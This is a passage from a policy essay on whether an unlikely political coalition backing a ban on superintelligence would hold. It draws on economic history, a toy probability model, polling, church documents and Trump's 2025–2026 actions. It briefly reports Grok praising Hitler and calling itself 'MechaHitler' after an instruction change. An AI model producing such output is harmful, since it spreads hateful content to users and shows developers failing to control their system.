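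Stix and Maas supported the proposal with historical examples. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two prominent scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, gave nanotechnology a reputation as a divided field, and Stix and Maas think it lost a chance to influence policy. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a common set of policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. This history is good evidence that unity helps, but weaker evidence for unity without shared reasons. The missile scientists had developed a common understanding of how nuclear deterrence works and taught it to officials, so they agreed on much of the theory. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Stix and Maas mention only in passing, is a closer precedent.

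Stix and Maas were frank about what could go wrong, and each of their warnings applies to the superintelligence ban:

- The agreement may be brittle. Since the parties have not examined their differences, they don't know which future question will split them. For the ban's signers, one such question is what to do if superintelligence were proved safe.
- It is a stopgap. If two groups settle quickly on one policy, they may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer another.
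- It may be too vague. People can agree that developers should behave responsibly without agreeing on any rule. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because the parties have stopped discussing their principles and still have no policy.

The last objection applies to several of the Pro-Human AI Declaration's 33 principles, such as the one about sharing AI's wealth "broadly". The ban is less vague, but its supporters would still have to agree on the text of a bill.

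Stix and Maas also wrote about researchers, who mostly wanted the same thing from governments but disagreed about which problems came first. The superintelligence coalition, by contrast, includes groups that oppose each other on almost every other issue. Economists have a better-known example of opponents taking the same side.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some American states used to require bars and liquor stores to close on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. Neither group had to persuade the other. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) used this story to explain why so many costly regulations survive. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In an earlier government job, he had noticed that companies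 sometimes feared he would succeed in abolishing the rules they had to obey.

Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* made the stronger claim that lasting social regulation needs both kinds of supporter. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public argument, and the bootleggers fund the political effort. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to.

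This seems to contradict Rawls, who thought a consensus based only on group interests was bound to be fragile. But the bootleggers' interest is unusual because the law itself creates it. Every Sunday closing makes them more money and gives them another reason to defend the law. A ban on superintelligence would give few people such a direct return. Unions come closest, since a ban might protect their members' jobs, but a worker who keeps a job may never know the ban was responsible.

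The bootlegger also cares about the details of the law. He wants a limit on Sunday sales but would oppose a limit on Sunday drinking, which a Baptist might prefer. Yandle's best real example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which made new coal-fired power stations install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States welcomed the requirement, as did most environmental groups, although in some cases air quality got worse. So an alliance can be stable and still produce a worse rule than one of the allies wanted. For AI safety advocates, the equivalent would be a law that restricts chatbots but lets laboratories keep working towards superintelligence.

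An industry can also stop supporting a rule because its interests change. Yandle lists new technology, population movements, shifts in costs and new information as possible causes. Regulation protected AT&T's telephone monopoly, but it also barred the company from the new markets that microwave and satellite technology opened up. AT&T then had more to gain in those markets than in its protected one.

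Arkansas has provided an almost literal test. Jeremy Horpedahl describes it in the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions* and documents it from mandatory disclosure reports in *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*. Arkansas counties can vote on whether to allow alcohol sales, but supporters must first collect signatures from 38% of registered voters. Turnout is rarely above 50%, so a petition that qualifies already has more than enough support to win. The opponents' best strategy is therefore to challenge the signatures in court, which takes money.

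In 2008, churches in Sharp County, Arkansas, gave about $17,000 to keep the county dry. Liquor stores in neighbouring counties, which would have lost customers, and distributors in Missouri gave another $56,000. The two campaigns were separate, and the churches' side was unhappy when the courts merged their lawsuits. One of its members insisted that taking alcohol money had never been an option. But together the campaigns spent almost all their money on legal fees, and the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected enough petition signatures to keep the question off the ballot.

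Four years later the liquor stores did not rejoin the churches, and Horpedahl could not discover why. The churches, whose reason for opposing alcohol had presumably not changed, raised about $11,000, spent most of it on advertising and nothing on lawyers, and lost.

Other counties followed a similar pattern. Of the 11 that legalised sales after 2006, only one had faced a well-funded campaign by liquor stores. In that county, the campaign for legalisation, funded largely by Walmart, spent over four times as much. The stores' money probably achieved less than these figures suggest, because store owners have little reason to fund a campaign they expect to lose. Still, Sharp County is a clear example of a coalition that could not replace the member who left.

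### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows when a broader coalition would solve that problem. Suppose a measure needs 40 points of support. AI safety advocates bring 15 points and have a 0.95 chance of staying until the vote. Religious groups bring 20 and have a 0.85 chance of staying, and the populist right brings 25 and has a 0.6 chance. Each bloc stays or leaves as a whole.

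Suppose first that the blocs decide independently. If the populist right leaves, the other blocs have at most 35 points and the measure fails. If it stays, the measure needs only one of the other two, and the chance that both leave is 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.0075. The probability that the measure passes is 0.6 × 0.9925, or about 0.60. The coalition is roughly as reliable as its least reliable member, and making the advocates perfectly loyal would barely help. The liquor stores in Sharp County were in the same position as the populist right is here.

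Left populists would add 15 points and have a 0.8 chance of staying. If the populist right stays, the measure is almost certain to pass (0.9985). If it leaves, the other three blocs have 50 points and can still win, but only if all of them stay, which has a chance of 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 0.65. The measure's overall chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.9985 + 0.4 × 0.646, or about 0.86. Adding left populists helps because the other blocs can now win without the populist right, which is no more likely to stay than before.

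That calculation depends heavily on the groups staying or leaving independently. Suppose instead that religious groups stay exactly when the populist right stays, perhaps because many people belong to both and trust the same politician. When the populist right leaves with its 25 points, the religious groups' 20 go too, leaving the advocates and left populists with only 30. The probability falls back to 0.60, so recruiting the left populists has not raised it.

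Part of the drop in probability comes from the religious groups' reliability falling from 0.85 to 0.6. If they had become that unreliable but still decided independently, the probability would have been 0.78. The link between the two blocs accounts for the rest of the drop, from 0.78 to 0.60.

Links can be weaker than this, and they can also run in the opposite direction:

| Coalition | How the blocs' decisions are linked | Chance of reaching 40 points |
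|---|---|---|
| Advocates, religious groups, populist right | Independent | 0.60 |
| The same, plus left populists | Independent | 0.86 |
| All four | Religious groups still stay 85% of the time, but leave only if the populist right does | 0.79 |
| All four | Religious groups stay exactly when the populist right stays | 0.60 |
| All four | Left populists stay exactly when the populist right leaves | 0.92 |

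The last row shows a surprising result. Left populists who behave like this stay only 40% of the time, half as often as before, yet the coalition does better with them because they are there when it needs them. Adding allies helps only if their reasons don't all fail at the same time, so a less reliable ally can be more useful than a loyal one if its reasons fail at a different time from the others'.

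An economist who had served in several administrations concluded in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that the moral arguments that succeed in Washington vary dramatically with who is in power. A coalition that can argue from both human dignity and workers' rights may therefore be less vulnerable to election results than one with a single argument.

The model leaves out the chance that a new ally will drive away an old one, as the history of Humans First suggests could happen. With these numbers, that would matter little. Even if the left populists' arrival were certain to make the populist right leave, the other three blocs would still succeed with a probability of about 0.65, slightly better than the original coalition. But if the measure needed 51 points, those three would always fall one point short. An advocate deciding whether to risk losing an ally therefore needs to know how many votes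 the measure requires.

It also covers only one vote. If opponents could force a new vote every year, and every bloc made a fresh decision each time, even the coalition with a 0.86 chance of winning once would have a little under a 50% chance of winning five in a row. The original three blocs would have about a 7% chance.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and how closely the blocs' departures are linked is probably harder to estimate than the loyalty of any one bloc. Advocates can still ask what event would make each ally leave and who else would leave because of it. A company's concession on chatbots might satisfy some parents and religious groups but few unions. An instruction from Trump would reach much of the populist right and perhaps many evangelicals, and might bring some progressives closer to the coalition. Fear of losing to China could affect nearly everyone at once.

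## What happens when an ally's complaint is answered

A company that wanted to weaken the coalition against superintelligence could make a concession that satisfies an ally's complaint but does nothing about misalignment. This would be easier than proving that its systems were safe. Companies and politicians have already made several such concessions, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the coalition, and these suggest which allies are easy to satisfy.

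### Chatbots with the right politics

dr_s expected many conservatives to lose interest once chatbots stopped sounding left-wing. Musk had promoted Grok since 2023 as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and in early July 2025 his company, xAI, told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI withdrew the instruction and apologised. So a company can change a chatbot's politics cheaply, as dr_s said, but it may not get the change it wanted. To an AI safety advocate this looks like a small case of the control problem. A conservative who only wanted a chatbot without left-wing opinions could reasonably see a bug and wait for the next version.

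Two weeks later Trump turned the complaint into policy. Under his order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", agencies may buy only language models (the systems behind chatbots) that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main ideology to keep out. It covers only what the government buys, although a company that also sells to the public may not want to maintain two versions. It does not limit how capable a model may become, and on the same day Trump signed another order to speed up permits for data centres. People who objected only to bias got much of what they wanted from a president who was also helping the companies build faster.

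The executives were also building ties with Trump. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and the day after the inauguration he appeared with Trump at the White House to announce Stargate. On 4 September Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other technology executives dined with Trump in Washington, where the National Conservatism Conference ended the same day. That month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump.

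None of this appeased the speakers at the conference. Six weeks after the order, they still spent nearly half the panels on technology. The speakers are therefore evidence against dr_s's view. But people who give speeches about Big Tech are probably harder to satisfy than the far larger number of people who are tired of being lectured by a chatbot.

### What Republicans think of AI companies

The best evidence about ordinary Republicans comes from a poll on company reputations. In May 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap was 1 point in 2024.

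The Axios Harris Poll 100 has three stages (Axios, 2026). In December 2025, the polling firm Harris asked 6,226 American adults which companies had the best and worst reputations, and listed the 100 they named most often. Between 13 February and 3 March 2026, it asked 18,523 people which of those companies they knew and had them rate a few on qualities such as trust and character. About 325 people rated each company, and Harris combined their ratings into a score. In April and May, it asked two further samples of just over 2,000 people each more general questions.

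Republicans also rated Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X higher than Democrats did, by a widening margin. SpaceX, Nvidia and Amazon were among Republicans' ten top-rated companies for the second year running, according to Axios (2026). 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm their careers and wages (40% to 32%).

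This is roughly what dr_s would have predicted, but the gap could have widened because either party's opinion changed, and only a change among Republicans bears on whether conservatives' complaints have been answered. Axios gave the gap for OpenAI without the two parties' separate scores. The company ranked 68th in 2026, as it had in 2024, when Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) reported its overall score as 71.8. If Republicans had warmed to OpenAI and Democrats' opinion had stayed the same, its rank would probably have risen, so it seems likelier that Democrats' opinion also fell. The Harris Poll attributes much of the change to Democrats' worries about jobs and about a few companies having too much power, and some of it to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI.

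The numbers are also imprecise. If 110 Republicans and 110 Democrats rated OpenAI, and individual scores typically fell about 20 points from the average (both figures are guesses), chance could move the gap by about 5 points either way. A 12-point gap would still reflect a real difference, but if the measured gap is 1 point, the true gap could easily be 4 or 5 points in either direction. Harris also revised its formula in 2026, dropping innovation and growth among other things. Overall scores changed by only 0.1 points on average, though the gap for a single company could have changed more.

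Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was the exception. It ranked 15th in its first year in the poll, with a gap of 1 point. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) puts the average gap among the ten highest-rated companies at 2.3. The Washington Times (2026) exaggerated when it reported that Democrats had almost no favourable view of AI companies, since a company despised by half the country would be very unlikely to rank 15th.

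Anthropic's small gap doesn't show that Republicans ignore Trump's opinion when they judge AI companies. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after it refused to let the government use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. He gave that order on 27 February, four days before Harris finished collecting ratings, so most of the people who rated Anthropic did so before they could have heard of it.

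None of these figures measures support for a ban on superintelligence. A Republican could admire Nvidia's profits and still want to prohibit superintelligence. Harris writes that its data do not show Americans asking companies to stop innovating, but it asked about reputations, and most adults in FLI's poll had opposed developing superhuman AI for now. Harris also did not separate the populist right from other Republicans, many of whom never had much against the technology industry. To test dr_s's prediction properly, a pollster would have to ask the same conservatives about a ban before and after a company answered one of their complaints.

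Another survey suggests that the complaint may also weaken when an ally trusts the government in power. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. A Republican who fears an unaccountable elite may feel safe leaving superintelligence to regulators chosen by a president they voted for. That feeling would presumably fade under a Democratic president, making them a better ally during that presidency.

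### Companions and pornography

Less than a week after the "MechaHitler" episode, xAI gave Grok animated "companions". One of them, Ani, flirts with users and strips to her underwear if they keep talking to her. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group with conservative roots, demanded that xAI remove her. The company instead added a "spicy" setting for generating images and video. By September, as Ball noticed, Musk had lost much of the goodwill that Grok's politics had earned him among social conservatives. The following January, people used Grok to digitally undress real women and children in photographs, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually sides with the industry, called such images unacceptable.

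Some conservatives want fewer restrictions on what chatbots produce because they dislike censorship, while others want more because they dislike pornography. xAI pleased the first group and offended the second, in part by loosening its restrictions. A company could in principle satisfy both with a chatbot that jokes about anything except sex, but it would have to give up sexual content that people pay for.

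Friendly ownership did not prevent anger at Grok, but the anger did not obviously spread to Musk's other companies. Republicans still counted SpaceX among their favourites in a survey that began a few weeks after the January scandal. The anger was also mostly about how AI was used. In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children. Even if it became law and every company obeyed, laboratories could keep working towards superintelligence as before.

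Hawley's record is a reason not to push this argument too far. A month earlier, he and Blumenthal had introduced another bill that would have the government test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. He evidently didn't need to choose between the two worries. A parent who supported him because of AI companions might also support the testing bill, or might stop paying attention once the bill on AI companions had passed.

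### Public ownership, profit-sharing and antitrust

Gage describes left populists as objecting only to who controls AI, not to the technology. If that is right, a change of owner would satisfy them.

A company could comply with several policies proposed by Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and still build superintelligence. In October 2025, his staff on a Senate committee warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They recommended a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and a share of company stock and board seats for employees. Sanders also said that month that the government should break up OpenAI.

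None of the remedies would reliably reduce the danger. Breaking up a laboratory produces several smaller ones whose staff know how to do the same work. They might go more slowly with less money and fewer computers, or they might race each other. A government that owned the laboratories outright could order them to stop, and would not need to please investors. But it would have its own reasons to hurry, and a publicly owned superintelligence would be no easier to control. Partial ownership would probably change even less. The chipmaker Intel carried on making chips after Trump's government took a stake of about 10% in August 2025, a deal Sanders welcomed because taxpayers would get something back for their subsidies.

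Profit-sharing might turn supporters of a ban into opponents. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund that holds part of the state's oil revenue, so most Alaskans have a small personal reason to want the oil to keep flowing. An AI dividend would give every household a similar reason to oppose a prohibition. Like Yandle's bootleggers, these households would have a financial motive, but to fight a restriction rather than defend one.

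Even if left populists got these things, Sanders would probably still want some kind of halt. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on building data centres to give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one. The bill would lift the moratorium once there were national safeguards for workers, consumers and others, so a political bargain could end it. But Sanders has also warned repeatedly that people could lose control of a superintelligent AI, and a bargain over wages wouldn't address that danger. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that he and Bannon were the main speakers at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026.

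Some of his supporters, however, may see a halt mainly as a way to make the companies negotiate over jobs and money, and they would no longer need it after a good settlement. Hollywood's screenwriters are a modest precedent. They went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and returned to work after the studios agreed, among other things, not to force writers to use it or to treat its output as a writer's source material. The studios kept the right to use AI. The writers had never asked anyone to stop developing it, so they had no ban to abandon, but their union does seem to have cared about the terms on which its members would live with the technology.

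Nobody has yet answered the left's complaint on a large enough scale to test whether left populists would stay in the coalition afterward. They look like reliable allies now partly because they have been offered so little. If Harris is right about why Democrats have turned against AI companies, the complaint is growing.

### What the churches object to

dr_s trusted churches to be coherent about AI because human dignity is central to what they teach. Their recent documents are coherent. They mostly apply the principle to particular uses of AI, however, and a government could regulate those uses without stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

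The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that Pope Francis approved in January 2025, discusses existential risk in its passage on warfare. It says the danger "demands serious attention", but that the more immediate concern is what malicious people might do with AI. The note endorses a prohibition on weapons that can kill without human direction. For AI in general, it recommends evaluating each application in context to determine whether it promotes human dignity and the common good.

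The Vatican's note also warns that people who look to AI for meaning risk making a substitute for God, which is idolatry. Miller had made a similar complaint to the national conservatives. But this objection is to how people treat AI, and a company could build a superintelligence that nobody worshipped. A better argument for a ban could start from the note's closing remarks, where the Vatican holds that AI should complement human intelligence and not replace its richness. If a machine outperformed people at nearly every mental task, there would seem to be little left for it to complement. The Vatican does not draw that conclusion, but a Catholic supporter of the ban could.

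Some Vatican theologians have come closer to objecting to superintelligence itself. In *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, which the Vatican (2026) published in March, the International Theological Commission, an advisory body, criticises the race to build AGI for its lack of caution and regards knowledge without a body, relationships or moral sense as "a threat to the true good of humanity". It also warns that AGI's consequences could "risk escaping human control". The commission is mainly worried that people will weaken or abandon their own abilities and then ask AI to manage the resulting problems. If so, people could reduce the danger by keeping up their skills and staying in charge of decisions. The misalignment argument differs because it holds that even a skilled and attentive population could lose control of a system that was better at planning than they were.

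Pope Leo XIV could have settled the matter in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) about AI. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticized him for discussing neither AGI nor the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it, and for offering retraining as an answer to mass unemployment. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, hoped that the Church would join a broad alliance against reckless AI companies, but thought the encyclical's worst flaw was its omission of misaligned superintelligence. He traced the omission to a paragraph in which Leo holds that AI systems only imitate certain functions of human intelligence and do not understand what they produce. Someone who believes this might wrongly infer that AI could never seriously challenge people, even though a chess program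 can beat a grandmaster whether or not it understands chess.

In another paragraph, which Haggstrom admired, Leo writes that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. He wants public debate about them, and political involvement "capable of slowing things down". So if researchers learned to make a superintelligence do exactly what its developers intended, the AI safety advocates could be satisfied, but Leo would still be concerned about who those developers were. Conversely, an open and fair process for choosing an AI's values could meet much of his concern even if nobody knew how to make the system adopt them.

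Leo has since spoken about the larger risks. The subject became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown and warned of losing control of AI systems, as Nicastro recounts. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, points out that the Pope had been talking about a pause long before that. Two Catholic AI experts told Christian (2026), in *Experts*, that the calls to slow down were worth heeding. On a flight home from France later that month, Leo told reporters that he could still "sleep at night" but that people should not dismiss warnings about the risks to humanity, as OSV News reported in *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026). He was not in "panic mode", as Dulle (2026) put it in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*, but thought people could not just sit back.

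A month later the Pope told AI researchers at the Vatican that the most urgent task was to find international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, quotes him as saying that people must guide and change AI and, "when necessary, reject its applications". International institutions of that kind could enforce a ban, so AI safety advocates have good reason to want his help. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, praised the Vatican's moral leadership that autumn, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. But the Pope could reject some applications of AI and still support a strong international regulator that allowed superintelligence to be developed.

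Even Paolo Benanti, the Vatican adviser who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, may be open to its development under some conditions. *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* presents his argument that ensuring AI never becomes humanity's master is a moral imperative. But he also wrote that development must not proceed "without sufficient oversight", which suggests that it might proceed with enough. AI companies have ample opportunity to assure the Church that oversight is sufficient. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that church leaders have been holding talks with technology executives for nearly a decade, and that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the encyclical's launch. FLI had kept the industry out of the New Orleans meeting to avoid that kind of influence.

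American Protestants' views are harder to summarise because no one speaks for them all. The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the country, and the heads of its seminaries and agencies supported Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). It advises ministers on such things as sermons, privacy and counselling, and recommends neither embracing AI uncritically nor naively rejecting it. It doesn't mention superintelligence, but that means little because its subject is ministry. Two of its theological claims matter more: that no human invention can diminish people's God-given dignity, and that God is in control of AI's development and nothing anyone creates will surprise him. A believer could accept both and still support a ban, since trusting in God doesn't rule out taking precautions. But accepting them makes it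 harder to argue that superintelligence must be stopped because it would take human dignity away.

Individual believers have gone further than their institutions. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump supporting the rapid development of powerful AI tools, for example to cure diseases, but opposing autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control. Their letter distinguishes useful tools from superintelligence more clearly than most church documents do. Their objection depends partly on the control problem, but Moore has separately called superintelligent machines immoral, a complaint that no feature or regulation would answer. For an AI safety advocate deciding which religious allies to count on, whether someone objects to the machine or to its uses probably matters more than which church they belong to.

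### Complaints, answers and evidence

| Reason for opposing AI | What would answer it without making superintelligence safe | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots have left-wing politics | Neutral or conservative chatbots | Trump's 2025 order and Grok offered this. NatCon speakers kept complaining. Nobody has measured the effect on support for a ban. |
| Technology companies are hostile to conservatives | Owners and regulators whom conservatives trust | OpenAI's partisan gap grew from 1 to 12 points, partly because Democrats probably cooled. |
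| Chatbots corrupt children and sexual morals | Withdrawing the products or keeping children away from them | Musk's politics did not protect Grok from conservative anger, but SpaceX stayed popular with Republicans. |
| A few rich people own and control AI | Public ownership, profit-sharing or antitrust action | Largely untried. Sanders wants a moratorium on data centres as well, and also fears loss of control. |
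| AI will take people's jobs | Contracts that limit its use, shorter hours or a share of the profits | Screenwriters settled for limits on use in 2023, though they had not sought a ban. |
| Some uses of AI violate human dignity | Rules for those uses, and institutions to enforce them | Most Vatican texts take this approach. Southern Baptist leaders gave advice on using AI in ministry. |
| Superintelligence is wrong in itself | Nothing short of not building it | Moore takes this view, and the Vatican's theological commission comes close to it. |

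## What happens when a movement's leader takes the other side

A company usually has to make a concession to satisfy an ally with a complaint. A leader the ally trusts can get the same result without a concession, by saying the complaint is wrong. dr_s expected Trump to do this sooner or later, and much of the populist right to go along with him. In September 2026 Trump called the fears about AI a hoax, four months after some of his best-known supporters asked him for stricter rules.

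Political scientists had already studied two similar situations. In one, Trump took positions his own voters were supposed to dislike. In the other, many members of a protest movement stopped protesting after their party won an election.

### Following Trump in either direction

A leader cue is a signal from a trusted political leader that followers use to form or change their opinion. Few people have time to study the minimum wage or the testing of AI models, so many take their view from a politician who seems to share their values. That can be as sensible as taking a doctor's advice without reading the medical journals. But people may also agree with a leader out of loyalty, because agreeing with him is part of being on his side. The difference matters to a coalition because someone who uses Trump as a source of information might switch to Bannon or a computer scientist if either seemed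 better informed, while a loyal follower might not.

Loyalty is hard to detect because leaders mostly say things their supporters already believe. If a Republican president proposes a tax cut and Republican voters cheer, they may be following him, or they may just like tax cuts. Trump made it possible to separate the two because he had at various times taken both the liberal and the conservative side of the same issues. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) used his real statements in a survey experiment early in his first presidency. Before giving their own views on a policy, such as a higher minimum wage, some people read that Trump took the liberal side, others read that he took the conservative side, and a control group read nothing about him. Because assignment was random, any large difference between the groups' answers had to come from what they read about Trump.

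A Republican with firm conservative principles should answer the same way in all three groups, while a loyalist should follow Trump left or right. Barber and Pope found many loyalists. The people most likely to follow Trump in either direction were those who knew little about politics, those who approved of him, strong Republicans and, more surprisingly, self-described conservatives, who might have been expected to resist a liberal cue the most. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty moves opinion more than ideological principle does.

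This should worry AI safety advocates, because strong Republicans who approve of Trump and call themselves conservative are roughly the people the advocates hoped to recruit at the National Conservatism Conference. Voters have also had less time to form a view on AI than on the minimum wage, so they may be easier to sway.

People in the experiment, however, answered seconds after reading one sentence that nobody disputed, whereas a regular listener to Bannon's podcast hears two people they trust disagree. A follow-up study, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (2023), cites work by Agadjanian showing that conflicting information from within a party weakens the effect of its cues. So Trump's influence over his supporters' views on AI should depend partly on whether they hear other people on the right contradict him.

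### The antiwar movement after Obama's election

People can leave a movement without changing their minds about its cause. The American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan lost most of its Democrats in 2009, while both wars continued.

*The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (Heaney and Rojas, 2011) draws on 5,398 surveys of demonstrators at 27 antiwar protests between January 2007 and December 2009, interviews with 40 of the movement's leaders, and observation of its vigils, planning meetings and parties. Democrats fell from 37% of participants in January 2009, the month of Barack Obama's inauguration, to 19% in November, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). Over the same months, the share who belonged to third parties rose from 16% to 34%. Obama had meanwhile kept troops in Iraq and escalated the war in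 Afghanistan, which should have drawn more people to the protests.

The crowds also shrank, from over 100,000 people at the largest protest, in January 2007, to only hundreds at protests in October 2009, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Econlib (2011).

Heaney and Rojas attribute this to the Democrats' motives for protesting. Democrats with stronger anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend, and they had much less to be angry about after their party won Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008. Rojas said more bluntly, in a passage that appears in First Things' *The Day Democrats Dumped the Antiwar Movement* (2010), that Democrats had been using the peace movement "as a platform for anti-Bush sentiment". Heaney and Rojas's later book, quoted in Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*, describes people demobilising after "a party victory" without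 a policy victory.

The percentages don't show how many people left, but we can make a rough estimate. If third-party members kept turning out in the same numbers all year, the total crowd must have roughly halved for their share to rise from 16% to 34%. The number of Democrats would have fallen by about three-quarters, and the number of people in neither group by about half. (Different protests attract different people, so these figures are only a guide.) This suggests that many people who weren't Democrats also stayed home, and the election result doesn't explain their absence as well. Heaney and Rojas think the Democrats' departure indirectly caused some of this decline by breaking up the movement's broadest coalition. The smaller, more radical coalitions that replaced it never reached a critical mass.

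Obama's election was not strictly a leader cue, since the Democrats' main opponent had simply lost power. The Democrats who stayed home from protests did not necessarily support the wars. Heaney and Rojas suggest that some may have moved on to other causes, such as health care reform.

The study gives reason to worry about the left of the AI coalition at least as much as the right. Bannon and Kremer campaigned for limits on AI while their own side held the White House, so hostility to the president can't have been their motive. But some progressives may be angry about AI partly because Trump promotes it. If a Democrat won the presidency in 2028 and went on building data centres, these progressives might lose interest, much as antiwar Democrats did. Some Republicans might then take up the cause out of opposition to the new president, and their support would be just as fragile.

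### The letter and the voluntary order

Trump's allies first appealed to him directly in mid-May 2026, when Humans First sent him a letter with more than 60 signatures supporting "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous AI systems before their release. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), the letter compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, attacked "unelected elites", and praised Trump's strong leadership throughout his presidency. Bannon told Axios that the letter took the campaign to the "next level".

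Around three dozen of the letter's signers were church leaders, as WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Michael Toscano, Geoffrey Miller and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Miller and Van Beek already belonged to the AI safety community. The letter is therefore better evidence of what safety advocates and Trump supporters could produce together than of what Trump supporters would have demanded by themselves.

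The letter's demands were also weaker than those of the Statement, which Bannon had signed the previous October. A company whose model passed the tests could release it and start on a more capable one. Most of the dangers in the letter, such as bioweapons, cyberattacks and automated fraud, come from people misusing AI. But the government approval required under the letter's proposal would at least give officials a way to stop a release.

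The White House was then preparing a weaker measure, a draft order under which companies could choose to give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Officials had started work on it after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the signing when executives were already travelling to the ceremony. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) attributes this to last-minute calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

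Twelve days later Trump signed the order after all, without a ceremony (PBS). Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical, but the period for government access was now up to 30 days (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order also ruled out what the letter had asked for, stating that nothing in its section on testing authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" (Miami Herald, *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*).

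Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and had signed the letter, replied that the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Bernie Sanders thought the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, but California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reports that he also welcomed it as Trump's first admission that AI poses a real threat. So in June, a loyal Trump supporter could still have believed that the president took the danger seriously and merely preferred light regulation.

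### Trump's September posts

By September, the heads of the leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had begun saying that development should slow down. On 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, Trump blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces" who he said were bringing up things that would never happen. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) quotes him summarizing the stakes as "Whoever wins AI wins."

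On social media he went further, calling the warnings a hoax and, by 14 September, describing the people who issued them as "treasonous" and "traitors" (Walker, 2026, *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself*). *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes another post from that week, in which he wrote of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said only China was happy about it.

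In a post on 19 September, Trump accused the Democrats of trying to destroy AI. He listed this among their supposed hoaxes, alongside Russia and his two impeachments, and claimed that it had begun with an attack on data centres. The post also promised a new AI czar and an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, according to *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026).

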